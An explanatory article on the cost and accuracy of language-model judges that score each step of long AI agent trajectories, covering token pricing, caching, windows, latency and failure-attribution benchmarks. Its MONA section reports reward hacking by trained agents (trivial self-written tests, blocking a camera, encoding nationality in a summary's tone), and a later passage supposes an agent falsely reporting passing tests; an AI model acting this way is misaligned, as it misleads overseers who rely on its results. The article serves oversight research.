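# The cost of judging every step of long AI agent trajectories, and ways to reduce it

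## What a step judge does and how its work is priced

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions. It calls a software tool, reads the output and uses it to choose the next call. The model that chooses the actions is the agent's policy. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug reads the bug report, searches the code, opens a few files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again, and submits a fix after about 50 actions. Each action and the output that follows it make up one step. The trajectory is the full record of the run, from the task description to the last output. Researchers call one complete attempt at a task, usually during training, a rollout.

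Developers often use a second language model to check the agent's work. An outcome judge gives one verdict on the finished result, while a step judge gives a verdict or a score on each step, so the bug fix needs about 50 of them. Step verdicts can show where a run went wrong, but they are expensive because the judge needs the history before each step to assess it, and that history grows as the run continues. Using people instead is impractical at scale. According to *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a human annotator needs about two hours for a single trajectory on SWE-bench, a test of agents on real software bugs.

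### What the judge receives and returns

*Counsel* is a dataset of step verdicts with human ratings of their quality, and its set-up is a good example of step-by-step judging. Pisupati and colleagues ran agents on customer-service tasks and on data-analysis programming tasks. For each call to the agent's model, they sent the judge a separate request containing instructions, descriptions of the agent's tools, the history up to that point and the agent's latest output. The request did not include later steps or the judge's earlier verdicts. The judge wrote a short critique and then a yes-or-no verdict on whether the step contained an error. It was instructed to report any error at all, including a repeated or unnecessary action.

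The judge is given the trajectory up to and including the action, but not the action's result. In the bug fix, a judge of step 30 would have the agent's edit but not the test run that exposes a mistake in it. This makes judging harder, but it also means the judge can give a verdict before the action takes effect, which is necessary when it works alongside a live agent. When each step is judged independently, every request includes the history again, so the total input grows faster than the number of steps.

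A yes-or-no verdict is coarse for exploratory work. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents. The labels are +1 for a step that advances the task, 0 for a reasonable step that achieves little, and −1 for a wrong or harmful step. Many of a coding agent's steps would be labelled 0, such as opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant. For training, a judge may instead return a step value, a number that estimates how much the step improves the chance that the task succeeds.

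### Three uses of a step verdict

**Reward in training.** In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. If only the outcome is rewarded, all 50 steps of the bug fix get the same reward, regardless of what each contributed. That reward can be a poor fit for individual steps. In the labels that Fan and colleagues collected for four groups of tasks, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct. The second range probably understates how many steps were sensible, because the labelling rule also marks a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier uncorrected mistake. Averaging over many rollouts removes some of this noise, so outcome reward can still work, but it provides little information about any one step.

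**Choice between candidate actions.** The policy can propose several next actions and let the judge pick one. An outcome verdict is of little help here, because the policy would have to play out every candidate to the end of the task, and many environments offer no way to go back and try the next one. Fan and colleagues tested a coarser version of this choice, in which a judge picks one of eight finished trajectories for each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, picking by predicted outcome alone gave 56.6% correct answers, and adding step verdicts raised that to 64.2%. All five judges tested improved, by 1.9 to 15 percentage points. The test appears to have had 53 questions, which would make 1.9 points one extra correct answer, so the smaller gains mean little. The results also don't establish that a judge can pick well among single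 actions.

A step judge can block a harmful action before it runs, whereas an outcome verdict comes after the damage. Fan and colleagues point out that a mathematician can cross out a bad line, but an agent often cannot undo sending the wrong email or deleting an essential file. In a small trial, Pisupati and colleagues let a judge demand one retry of each output from a customer-service agent running on GPT-5-mini. Over ten runs of 115 tasks, most variants of the judge made little difference. The only statistically significant gain came from giving the judge twenty example critiques that human annotators had rated fully correct.

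### A training method that needs a score for every step

Step verdicts are optional in most training, but they are part of the design of myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed this method as a defence against reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through behaviour its designers do not want. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later payoff and neither would succeed alone. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy.

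Ordinary reinforcement learning produces such plans because it credits an action with everything that follows. In situation s_i, it favours the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

where r is the reward for a step, E is the expected value and γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA drops the whole expectation and puts an overseer's opinion in its place:

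r_MONA(s_i, a_i) = r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the action, and the approval r_A is the overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer when the agent takes them. It no longer gains from writing trivial tests, because the reward for passing them in the next step is not credited to the test-writing step. Using the same step rewards as ordinary training, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model that scored lower than the ordinarily trained one on the reward being optimised, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

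The approval has to be a prediction, because the hacking came back when the researchers instead calculated it by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. In a loan-application task, the agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model picked up the signal. The version the researchers expect to suit most cases has the overseer predict an action's usefulness without seeing what the agent does next. The judge in *Counsel* has a similarly restricted view, though MONA needs a value and not just an error flag.

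A thousand rollouts of the 50-step bug fix need 1,000 outcome verdicts under ordinary training and 50,000 approval scores under MONA. A hand-written approval formula would cost almost nothing, but it is hard to imagine one for open-ended programming, so in practice a person or a model has to provide the scores. The original MONA experiments barely addressed this problem. The language-model experiments had two steps per attempt. The longer experiments took place in Camera Dropbox, a toy grid world in which the agent can block a camera to collect its reward twice, and there the researchers could derive the approval from a policy already known to behave well.

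*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when approval comes from a learned model. Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs, while MONA never did, with either perfect approval or the best learned approval model. But with the learned model, the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. These were pilot runs on a reduced budget, and the pattern looks more like an agent that has learned too little than one that has learned to cheat. Still, a weak approval model can prevent reward hacking but lose most of the agent's usefulness.

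Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step, and that it gives up good strategies the overseer cannot follow. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of that time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. They recommend making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which limits how many actions the overseer can safely judge at once.

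### Tokens, caching and waiting time

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters or three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Input tokens are everything in the request, and output tokens are everything the model generates. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the prices for that model, and Anthropic's price documentation lists those for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, and another version of it lists the standard prices for the small GPT-6 Luna.

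| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Output costs five times as much as input on all four. This matters even for a judge that returns only a yes or no, because many current models reason before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the company bills as output but never shows the customer. Anthropic charges the same for its models' thinking whether or not it returns a summary.

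The cached price applies when a request begins with the same text as a recent one, which lets the provider reuse its earlier processing. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for 30 minutes and requires the shared beginning to be at least 1,024 tokens long. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage and twice the input price for an hour. Because the match must start at the first token, a judge whose prompt opens with its own instructions, like the one in *Counsel*, cannot reuse text stored for the agent. Consecutive judge requests about the same trajectory, however, share nearly all their text.

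Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra judges step 30 of the bug fix. The request is 40,000 tokens long, and the judge generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 of critique and verdict. Without caching, the input costs 32 cents and the output 4.8 cents, for a total of about 37 cents. If 38,000 of the input tokens are already cached and the provider adds the other 2,000 to the cache, the input cost falls to about 3.5 cents and the total to about 8 cents, more than half of it for output. If the judge generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the output alone costs 41 cents. Whether input or output costs more therefore depends on caching and on how much reasoning the judge generates.

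Judging also takes time, which matters most when a judge must approve each action before it runs. At ten seconds per verdict, a 50-step run takes more than eight minutes longer. Providers charge more for faster responses and less for requests that can wait. Anthropic charges double for a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast, and OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its Ultrafast mode, rising to six times in March 2027. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight, and Anthropic halves the price of work submitted in batches. Developers can use these discounts to score finished trajectories, but not to approve live actions.

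### How to measure a judge's accuracy

A cheaper judge only saves money if its verdicts are still good enough, and a single accuracy figure may not show whether they are. Suppose the coding agent takes 1,000 steps over 20 runs, and 100 of those steps are bad. The judge flags 120 steps, of which 80 are bad.

- Precision is the share of flagged steps that are bad: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of bad steps that the judge flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
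- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73.
- The false positive rate is the share of good steps wrongly flagged: 40 of 900, or 4.4%.
- The false negative rate is the share of bad steps missed: 20 of 100, or 20%.

The judge is right about 940 of the 1,000 steps, an accuracy of 94%. A judge that never flagged anything would be useless but still reach 90%, so researchers prefer F1 when bad steps are rare. Precision also depends heavily on how rare they are. With only 10 bad steps in the 1,000 and the same two error rates, the judge would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 44 good steps, so its precision would drop to 15%. At a false positive rate of 4.4%, the judge would block about two good actions in a 50-step run.

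The human ratings in *Counsel* show how much a judge's precision can vary with the amount of reasoning a developer pays for. Annotators rejected 68 of the 430 flags that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B raised at high reasoning effort, and 187 of the 453 it raised at low effort. If every flag in the right place counts as correct, precision was 84% at high effort and 59% at low effort. Recall is unknown for both settings because the annotators rated only steps that a judge had flagged, and nobody counted the errors that the judges missed.

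## Calculating the cost of judging every step

The bill for judging one trajectory is

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are averages per call. Each way of making step judging cheaper lowers at least one of these factors. One-pass judging, in which the judge gets the whole trajectory in one request and returns a verdict on every step, cuts the calls to one. Showing the judge less history lowers the input tokens per call, and caching lowers the average price of those tokens. A small judge lowers both prices. Judging only some of the steps lowers the number of calls, though with caching the saving can be smaller than the share of steps skipped, because the judge still has to take in the steps between. In a cascade, a cheap judge answers first and passes only doubtful steps to an expensive one, so most calls move to the lower price.

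Savings on different factors multiply. In the example below, the input for judging 200 steps costs $164 with a large model that rereads the history at every step, and $0.02 with a small model that reads it once.

### Three ways to read a trajectory

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of using language models to find the step at which a team of agents went wrong, and derives how many input tokens each one uses. Let C be the number of tokens in the instructions and task description, T the average number of tokens per step, and n the number of steps.

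In one pass, the judge reads everything once:

C + nT

In step-by-step judging, request number i contains the instructions and the first i steps, which is C + iT tokens. Over n requests the instructions add up to nC, and the history adds up to T × (1 + 2 + … + n). That sum equals n(n+1)/2, so the total is

nC + T·n(n+1)/2

The cost is quadratic in n, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it. Zhang and colleagues let the judge stop at the first error it reports, so their formula replaces n with that step's number. A developer who needs a score for every step has to run the judge on all n steps.

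Binary search lies between the two. The judge reads the whole log and decides which half contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. This takes about log₂ n rounds. Round i costs C + nT/2^(i−1). The segments halve each round, so the history adds up to just under 2nT across all rounds.

This example uses a trajectory of 200 steps at 1,000 tokens each, with 2,000 tokens of instructions. The last column is for the same agent running twice as long.

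| Way of reading | Input tokens, 200 steps | Input tokens, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 202,000 | 402,000 |
| Binary search | 414,000 | 816,000 |
| Step by step | 20,500,000 | 81,000,000 |

In this example, judging every step takes about 100 times as much input as judging the whole trajectory in one pass. For a trajectory of n steps, the ratio is roughly n/2 when the instructions are short, so it is about 26 for a 50-step bug fix.

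Binary search costs little, but it returns the location of one error instead of a verdict on each of the 200 steps. It also assumes a single decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If both halves contain serious mistakes, the judge searches one half and never returns to the other. A successful run has no decisive error to find. The method therefore suits debugging after a failure, but is of little use for producing training rewards or checking a live agent.

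The measured gap was much smaller than 100 to 1. On failed runs of 5 to 130 steps, Zhang and colleagues counted 17,106 tokens for one pass, 34,659 for binary search and 87,720 for step by step. Binary search comes out at twice the cost of one pass, as the formula predicts. Step by step comes out at only five times, mainly because the judge could stop early. In a 50-step log with short instructions, stopping at about step 22 would give that ratio. (The cheapest method was also the worst at naming the exact step, which matters more for a judge of steps than the token count does.)

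Like its judge, an agent normally resends its whole history with each call. *PADMÉ* (2026), a pipeline that generates agent conversations for testing judges, found that 98% of the tokens it processed were input. A step-by-step judge that runs on the same model as the agent therefore has roughly the same input cost. If the judge reasons longer about each action than the agent did, judging costs more than running the agent.

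### What caching changes

Most of those 20.5 million tokens are repeats, which qualify for the cached price. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that the server stores the internal values the model computed for each token. Each token's values depend on all the tokens before it, so the server can reuse stored values only up to the first token that differs.

In the example, each request after the first repeats everything from the one before and adds 1,000 tokens. Only C + nT = 202,000 tokens are new, and the other 20.3 million are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the input price, the total cost is equivalent to 0.2 + 2.03, or about 2.2 million full-price tokens. This saves 89%, but the cost is still quadratic because the discount only multiplies the n² term by a constant. For 400 steps, the cost is equivalent to 8.5 million full-price tokens, almost four times as much.

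But the constant has shrunk. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for repeated input on most of its models, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charged a tenth on GPT-6 Astra and charges a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, repeated input on DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs a thirtieth, and all its prices double at peak hours. Google charges a tenth for Gemini 3.8 Flash plus an hourly storage fee, which would add about five cents if the example ran for an hour.

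The next table shows what the example costs at these late-2026 rates. The caching column gives the cost if all repeated text is read from the cache, including any surcharge for storing new text. The last column adds the cost of 500 reasoning tokens for each of the 200 verdicts.

| Model | One pass | Step by step, no caching | Step by step, cached | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.62 | $164.00 | $6.08 | $4.00 |
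| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.62 | $164.00 | $10.14 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.15 | $15.38 | $1.67 | $0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.13 | $13.53 | $0.58 | $0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $8.23 | $0.89 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.02 | $2.05 | $0.23 | $0.05 |

With caching, the bill is two-thirds higher on Astra than on Fable because Astra charges twice as much for repeated input. The Gemini figures will double on January 1, 2027, when a promotional price ends.

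Haiku 5.5 and Luna have the same base price of ten cents per million input tokens, but Haiku costs four times as much in this example because Anthropic charges five times its usual rates for any Haiku 5.5 request with more than 100,000 input tokens, including cached ones. Every request from step 99 onwards exceeds that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a similar rule for that model. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, the whole request is charged at double the usual rate for input and one and a half times the usual rate for output. A trajectory like this one would reach that threshold at step 271. Fable 5.2 has no such threshold.

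These figures depend on an almost perfect hit rate. In the example 99% of the input consists of repeats. If only 90% of it came from the cache and the rest paid Fable's $10 storage price, the input would cost about $24 instead of $6, since each missed token costs fifty times as much as a hit. Real hit rates vary widely:

- *PADMÉ* recorded 91.5% for one of its models over tens of thousands of agent calls, and caching cut its total bill by a factor of two to four.
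- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges that check an answer against a list of criteria, one criterion per request. The cache served 79.7% of the input for one judge and 67.5% for another, while a third reported no cached tokens at all.
- *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) ran 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found savings of 41% to 80%. That is below the 89% in the calculation, presumably in part because caching doesn't discount output. The study also predates the steepest discounts.

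A developer who runs the judge on their own servers can get closer to the ideal. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a reward system for agents that operate a computer, found in its server logs that each request reused the entire previous one. Its cost model for such a judge therefore counts only the longest request. By that rule, the input for judging every step in the example would cost no more than the input for one pass. This slightly understates the cost, because the stored values take up memory that the server could use for other requests.

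Caching can also make published cost comparisons misleading. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, calculates judge costs at list price without caching but includes caching in its agent costs. Comparing the two figures directly could overstate the cost of judging relative to the cost of running the agent.

### Output tokens

Zhang and colleagues omitted output tokens from their formulas because an agent's name and a step number take only a few tokens. That is reasonable for a judge that answers in one word, since 200 such verdicts cost a cent or two on Fable or Astra. If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each verdict, the output costs $4.

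The $4 for reasoning adds little to an uncached input bill of $164, but it makes up 40% of the total when the input is cached and costs $6.08 on Fable. That brings the cost of judging step by step to $10.08. A one-pass judge that also reasons for 500 tokens about each step pays the same $4 plus $1.62 for input, or $5.62 in total. The gap between the two methods therefore shrinks from 100 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. For developers who use a large reasoning model with good caching, the choice between them mostly depends on accuracy and speed.

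*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows the same effect in real bills. Putting all the criteria into one request cut the input to about a third, but cost fell less than the number of requests did. Output made up 79% of the DeepSeek judge's bill with one criterion per request and 88% with all of them together.

One-pass judging limits reasoning more than step-by-step judging does, because the reasoning for every step must fit in one response. OpenAI caps a response from GPT-6 Astra at 128,000 tokens, which leaves 640 per step for a 200-step trajectory. A step-by-step judge could spend 5,000 tokens on each verdict, but at $40 per million tokens, that would cost $40 for the run, far more than the cached input.

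### Windows and summaries

The remaining way to lower the input cost is to send less history. With a sliding window, the judge gets the instructions and only the last k steps, so the total is at most

n(C + kT)

which grows in proportion to n. For the last ten steps, the example needs about 2.4 million input tokens instead of 20.5 million.

But a sliding window prevents the server from reusing cached steps. Each time the oldest step drops out, the text after the instructions changes, and the server has to process all ten steps again. *SmoothAgent* (2026) describes this problem for agents that keep only their most recent turns. The server must rebuild its stored values for the remaining turns even though those turns haven't changed. On Fable, ten steps at full price cost eight cents per verdict, while reading 200 steps from the cache costs four cents. Over the whole trajectory, the window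 costs about $15.40, compared with $6.08 for the full history. The window's cost grows linearly and the full history's grows quadratically, so the window eventually becomes cheaper, but at these prices only beyond about 700 steps. On Luna, where repeated text costs a tenth of the input price, the window is already slightly cheaper at 200 steps.

A developer can keep most of both savings by trimming less often. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which studied agents that delete parts of their own context, points out that occasional deletion does little harm, while frequent deletion means repeatedly paying to store text without reading it back at the low price. Suppose the judge's history grows to 19 steps and then drops back to the latest ten. Between trims, every request extends the one before. Input for the 200 verdicts then costs about $4.20 on Fable, and the cost still grows linearly with the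 length of the trajectory. Except at the start of the run, the judge always sees at least ten steps.

Limiting the judge to a window of recent steps saves money but can make its judgments less accurate. The judge in *Counsel* was instructed to flag repeated actions, but a judge that sees only the last ten steps can't detect that the agent ran the same search thirty steps ago. It may also approve an edit that contradicts something the agent read at the start. An agent can reopen a file that has dropped out of its context, but a judge without tools has to decide from what it is given. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes this as a dilemma between the cost of reprocessing and the loss of information. How many steps are enough depends on what is being judged. A formatting check might need one, while judging whether a bug fix is still on course might need all of them.

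A running summary keeps some of the older information. A model condenses the early steps into a short text, which the judge reads along with the recent steps in full. Writing the summary adds a cost, charged at the output rate. If the trimming scheme above also produces a 2,000-token summary at each of its 18 trims, the total rises from $4.20 to about $6, the same as reading the full cached history. A summary written by Fable therefore saves nothing at 200 steps. Summaries start to save money on longer runs, when a cheaper model writes them, or when the full history would cross a price threshold like Haiku's.

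Many agents already summarise their own history, and a judge could reuse that text instead of generating its own summary. But the judge would then rely on the agent's account of what it did. If the agent writes that the tests passed when they didn't, the judge will base every later verdict on that mistake.

*AgentTrust* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, evaluates only the parts of the context that have changed. It compares blocks of the context with the previous version and evaluates the whole context only if at least a fifth is different. In a simulated session of 50 turns, about 89% of evaluations needed only the changes, which cut the estimated tokens per call by a factor of ten. However, the simulation assumed that one turn in ten edited earlier text, so the 89% follows almost directly from that assumption. The simulation also called no language model,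 so there is no evidence on how good verdicts based only on the changes would be.

### Waiting time

The cheapest way to judge a trajectory is not always the fastest. Once a trajectory is finished, the 200 requests of step-by-step judging don't depend on each other, so a developer can send them all at once and wait only for the slowest. If the judge reasons for 500 tokens per step and generates 100 tokens per second, the reasoning in each request takes five seconds. A judge that covers all 200 steps in one pass has to generate 100,000 tokens of reasoning in sequence, which takes about 17 minutes. Binary search has to run its eight rounds one after another, because each answer determines what the judge reads next.

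Rate limits can cancel this advantage. According to OpenAI, the lowest paid tier for GPT-6 Astra allows 500,000 tokens per minute, so 20.5 million tokens would take 41 minutes. The highest tier allows 40 million tokens per minute, so the same number would take about half a minute.

Sending all 200 requests at once also interferes with caching. A request can reuse only text that the server has already stored, so most of the requests may be billed at full price. If the provider's cache can match part of a stored request, sending the longest request first and the others after it finishes avoids this problem, because every shorter history is the beginning of the longest one. For work that isn't urgent, Anthropic applies its half-price batch rate to cached tokens too.

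A judge that has to approve each action of a live agent must check steps one at a time, because the agent doesn't produce step 31 until the judge has approved step 30. In tests reported in *MCAIR* (2026), which presents a method for detecting unfaithful agent behaviour, calls to a judge took one to three seconds on average, with inputs of only about 1,000 to 5,500 tokens. At that speed, 200 checks add between three and ten minutes to a run, and longer histories or more reasoning would add more. MCAIR's method instead uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the agent's model. Scoring takes less than 0.2 milliseconds once the system has captured those activations. The probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial API don't usually have.

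Slow tools also make live judging more expensive. If a test suite runs for ten minutes between two actions, a five-minute cache expires before the next verdict. At step 150 on Fable, processing the history again costs about $1.50, while reusing it from the cache would cost three cents. Anthropic's one-hour storage avoids this and adds about $1.20 to the example, so it saves money if it prevents even one cache expiry late in the trajectory. OpenAI also sells twelve-hour storage at 2.5 times the input price.

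## Benchmarks that compare ways of reading a trajectory

Because caching narrows the price gap between step-by-step and one-pass judging, the choice between them depends largely on which gives better verdicts. Several research groups have tested this by labelling the errors in a fixed set of trajectories, then varying how the judge reads them or the size of the judge model. The results favour different methods, partly because the groups asked their judges different questions.

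### One request for a whole computer-use task

*OSWorld-Pro* contains 305 tasks for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one task, the agent must produce a spreadsheet, a report based on it and a presentation. Each task has about nine subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. The trajectories average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. For every step, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours of work, or over 16 hours per task.

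The researchers tried three main designs for an automated judge. At first they asked the judge a separate question about every pair of step and subgoal. For an average task, this could take about 500 requests just to identify which subgoal each step targeted. The requests could run in parallel, but each included only one step, so the judge couldn't use the fact that agents work through the subgoals in order.

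They then gave the judge a memory by including in each request a list of the subgoals it had matched to earlier steps. This needed only one request per step, but the requests had to run one after another. The researchers noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier answers. In the final design, they put all the steps and screenshots into one request and asked for all four labels for every step.

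Neither of the discarded designs sent the full history with every request, so neither had the quadratic growth in tokens of ordinary step-by-step judging. The version with a memory already sent each screenshot only once, so moving to a single request saved mostly time and requests, and few tokens. *OSWorld-Pro* shows how closely a one-pass judge agrees with people, but it gives no scores for the discarded designs, so its results don't show whether a one-pass judge is more accurate than one that reads a step at a time.

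Request size also limited one-pass judging. A single request could contain hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. Claude, Gemini and open-weight models returned errors about request size, number of images or context length.

The next table compares the three sizes of GPT-5.6, from Sol, the largest, to Luna, the smallest. The step score is macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers), averaged over the four labels. The subgoal column shows how often the judge correctly decided whether the agent ever completed a subgoal. The last two columns show the average price per trajectory, over 305 trajectories, and per step, over about 16,800 steps.

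| Judge and reasoning effort | Step score | Subgoals | Total price | Per trajectory | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 95.4 | 95.6% | | | |
| Sol, maximum | 82.0 | 94.1% | $249.60 | $0.82 | 1.5¢ |
| Sol, none | 74.8 | 83.8% | $188.99 | $0.62 | 1.1¢ |
| Terra, maximum | 80.9 | 93.9% | $155.04 | $0.51 | 0.9¢ |
| Terra, none | 77.2 | 91.5% | $95.36 | $0.31 | 0.6¢ |
| Luna, maximum | 75.7 | 91.2% | $15.45 | $0.05 | 0.09¢ |
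| Luna, none | 71.0 | 84.3% | $9.53 | $0.03 | 0.06¢ |

The cheapest judge costs one twenty-sixth as much as the most expensive and scores 11 points lower. Input accounts for most of the cost, because an average trajectory takes about 145,000 input tokens and the judge generates only 2,000 to 18,000. Raising Sol's reasoning effort from none to maximum therefore adds only a third to the cost. A smaller model with more reasoning can also be better value than a larger one. Terra at maximum effort slightly outscored Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less. These figures all use the rate for short requests, so the longest trajectories might cost more.

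The average step score hides large differences between the labels. Sol at maximum effort nearly matched the second annotator on which subgoal a step targeted (97.0 against 98.4) and whether the step completed it (94.3 against 97.6). It did much worse on feasibility (61.9 against 91.6) and progress (74.7 against 94.1). The researchers suspect that these two labels are more subjective, but that can't fully explain the gap, since two people working independently still agreed on them most of the time.

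The judges called subgoals feasible too often. Annotators marked 15.3% of steps as working on an infeasible subgoal, while Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort. Sol scored 61.9, a modest improvement on the roughly 46 that a judge would get by answering "feasible" every time.

The weak progress scores matter more for training, because progress is the label closest to a step value. Luna scored between 46 and 54 on progress at every level of reasoning, which is close to chance, though it scored 93.3 on completion at maximum effort. A developer can find out when an agent finishes each subgoal for five cents per trajectory, but none of these judges can reliably credit the steps in between, even at 82 cents.

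An 82-cent verdict from Sol can cost less or more than the attempt it judges, depending on the agent. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5 used $3.36 worth of tokens per attempt, about four times the price of the verdict. Luna completed nearly as many tasks for $0.51 per attempt, which is less than the verdict costs. The agent prices account for caching and the judge prices don't, but a one-pass judge has little repeated text to cache.

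### Finding the step that caused a failure

Research on failure attribution directly compares one-pass and step-by-step judging. The judge receives a failed run and has to name the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This task is narrower than judging every step because each run usually has only one right answer.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of judging on Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. On the longer runs, one-pass judging found 4.4% of the decisive steps, and step-by-step judging found 7.9% with about five times as many tokens. A hybrid that first identified the responsible agent in one pass and then checked steps individually found 12.3%, but it used 149,177 tokens per run, almost nine times as many as one pass. There were only about 58 longer runs, so the gap between 4.4% and 7.9% is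 two runs, and all three methods were too inaccurate to be useful.

Newer models do better on the same data. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on part of the longer runs. The models found between 25% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) of the decisive steps. The percentages imply a test set of 28 runs, which is too few to rank the models but enough to show a clear improvement on the 2025 results.

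Two other groups compared one-pass judging, step-by-step judging and binary search, in which the judge repeatedly picks the half of the log that contains the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on Who&When with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, then repeated the test on 300 text-only runs from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a larger benchmark with artificially inserted errors. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used its own benchmark, TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with more complete records. The table gives the share of decisive steps that each method identified exactly, as a range where there were several judge models.

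| Benchmark | Tested by | One pass | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 14.7–17.9% | 22.3–27.2% | 31.5–37.5% |
| *Who&When Pro* | Deng and colleagues | 68.3–71.7% | 66.0–71.7% | 64.3–70.3% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues | 28.1% | 16.7% | 12.9% |

Judging step by step beats judging the whole trajectory in one pass on Who&When, the two methods are about equal on Who&When Pro, and one pass does better on TraceElephant. Binary search ranges from best to worst depending on the benchmark.

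On Who&When, counting answers within one step of the right one raises the accuracy of one-pass judges from 15–18% to 46–47%, ahead of the 41–42% for step-by-step judging. One-pass judges also named the responsible agent correctly more often (62% against 41–47%). They apparently found the right part of the log but named the wrong step. Some of these errors may be miscounts, in which case numbering the steps more clearly would be an easy improvement. A near miss is good enough for a developer looking for a bug, but in training it would penalise the wrong action.

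Step-by-step judging has a different weakness in these tests. The judge stops at the first error it reports, so one false alarm makes its answer for the whole run wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps, it reaches a decisive error at step 20 without a false alarm in 0.95¹⁹ of runs, or 38%, and one at step 50 in only 8%. A judge that scores every step continues after a false alarm, so these benchmarks probably understate how useful such a judge would be for training or monitoring.

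The tie on *Who&When Pro* may be a product of how its creators made the data. They replayed a successful run up to a chosen step and then inserted an error, which gave them 12,326 failed trajectories with known error locations. An inserted error can be conspicuous, and if one step's text reveals it, how the judge reads the rest of the trajectory makes little difference. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined runs from ALFAgent and smolagents, two agent systems in the benchmark that record their reasoning. It found that a classifier that saw the reasoning of only one step at a time still located the error at least 95% of the time. In ALFAgent, choosing the last step with any recorded reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Those two systems and a third, MathChat, supplied 211 of the 300 runs in the test by Deng and colleagues.

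Chen and colleagues suggest that step-by-step judging did worse on TraceElephant because the later requests became too long for the model to handle well. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for one-pass judging, whose single request contains at least as much of the trajectory as the longest step-by-step request.

A likelier reason is how TraceElephant defines the decisive step. If an agent makes a mistake and a later agent is responsible for catching it but doesn't, the annotators blame the later step. A judge that reads one step at a time can't see ahead, so it will tend to stop at the original mistake. On runs by SWE-Agent, a coding agent, step-by-step judging found only 3 of 44 decisive steps, while one-pass judging found 13.

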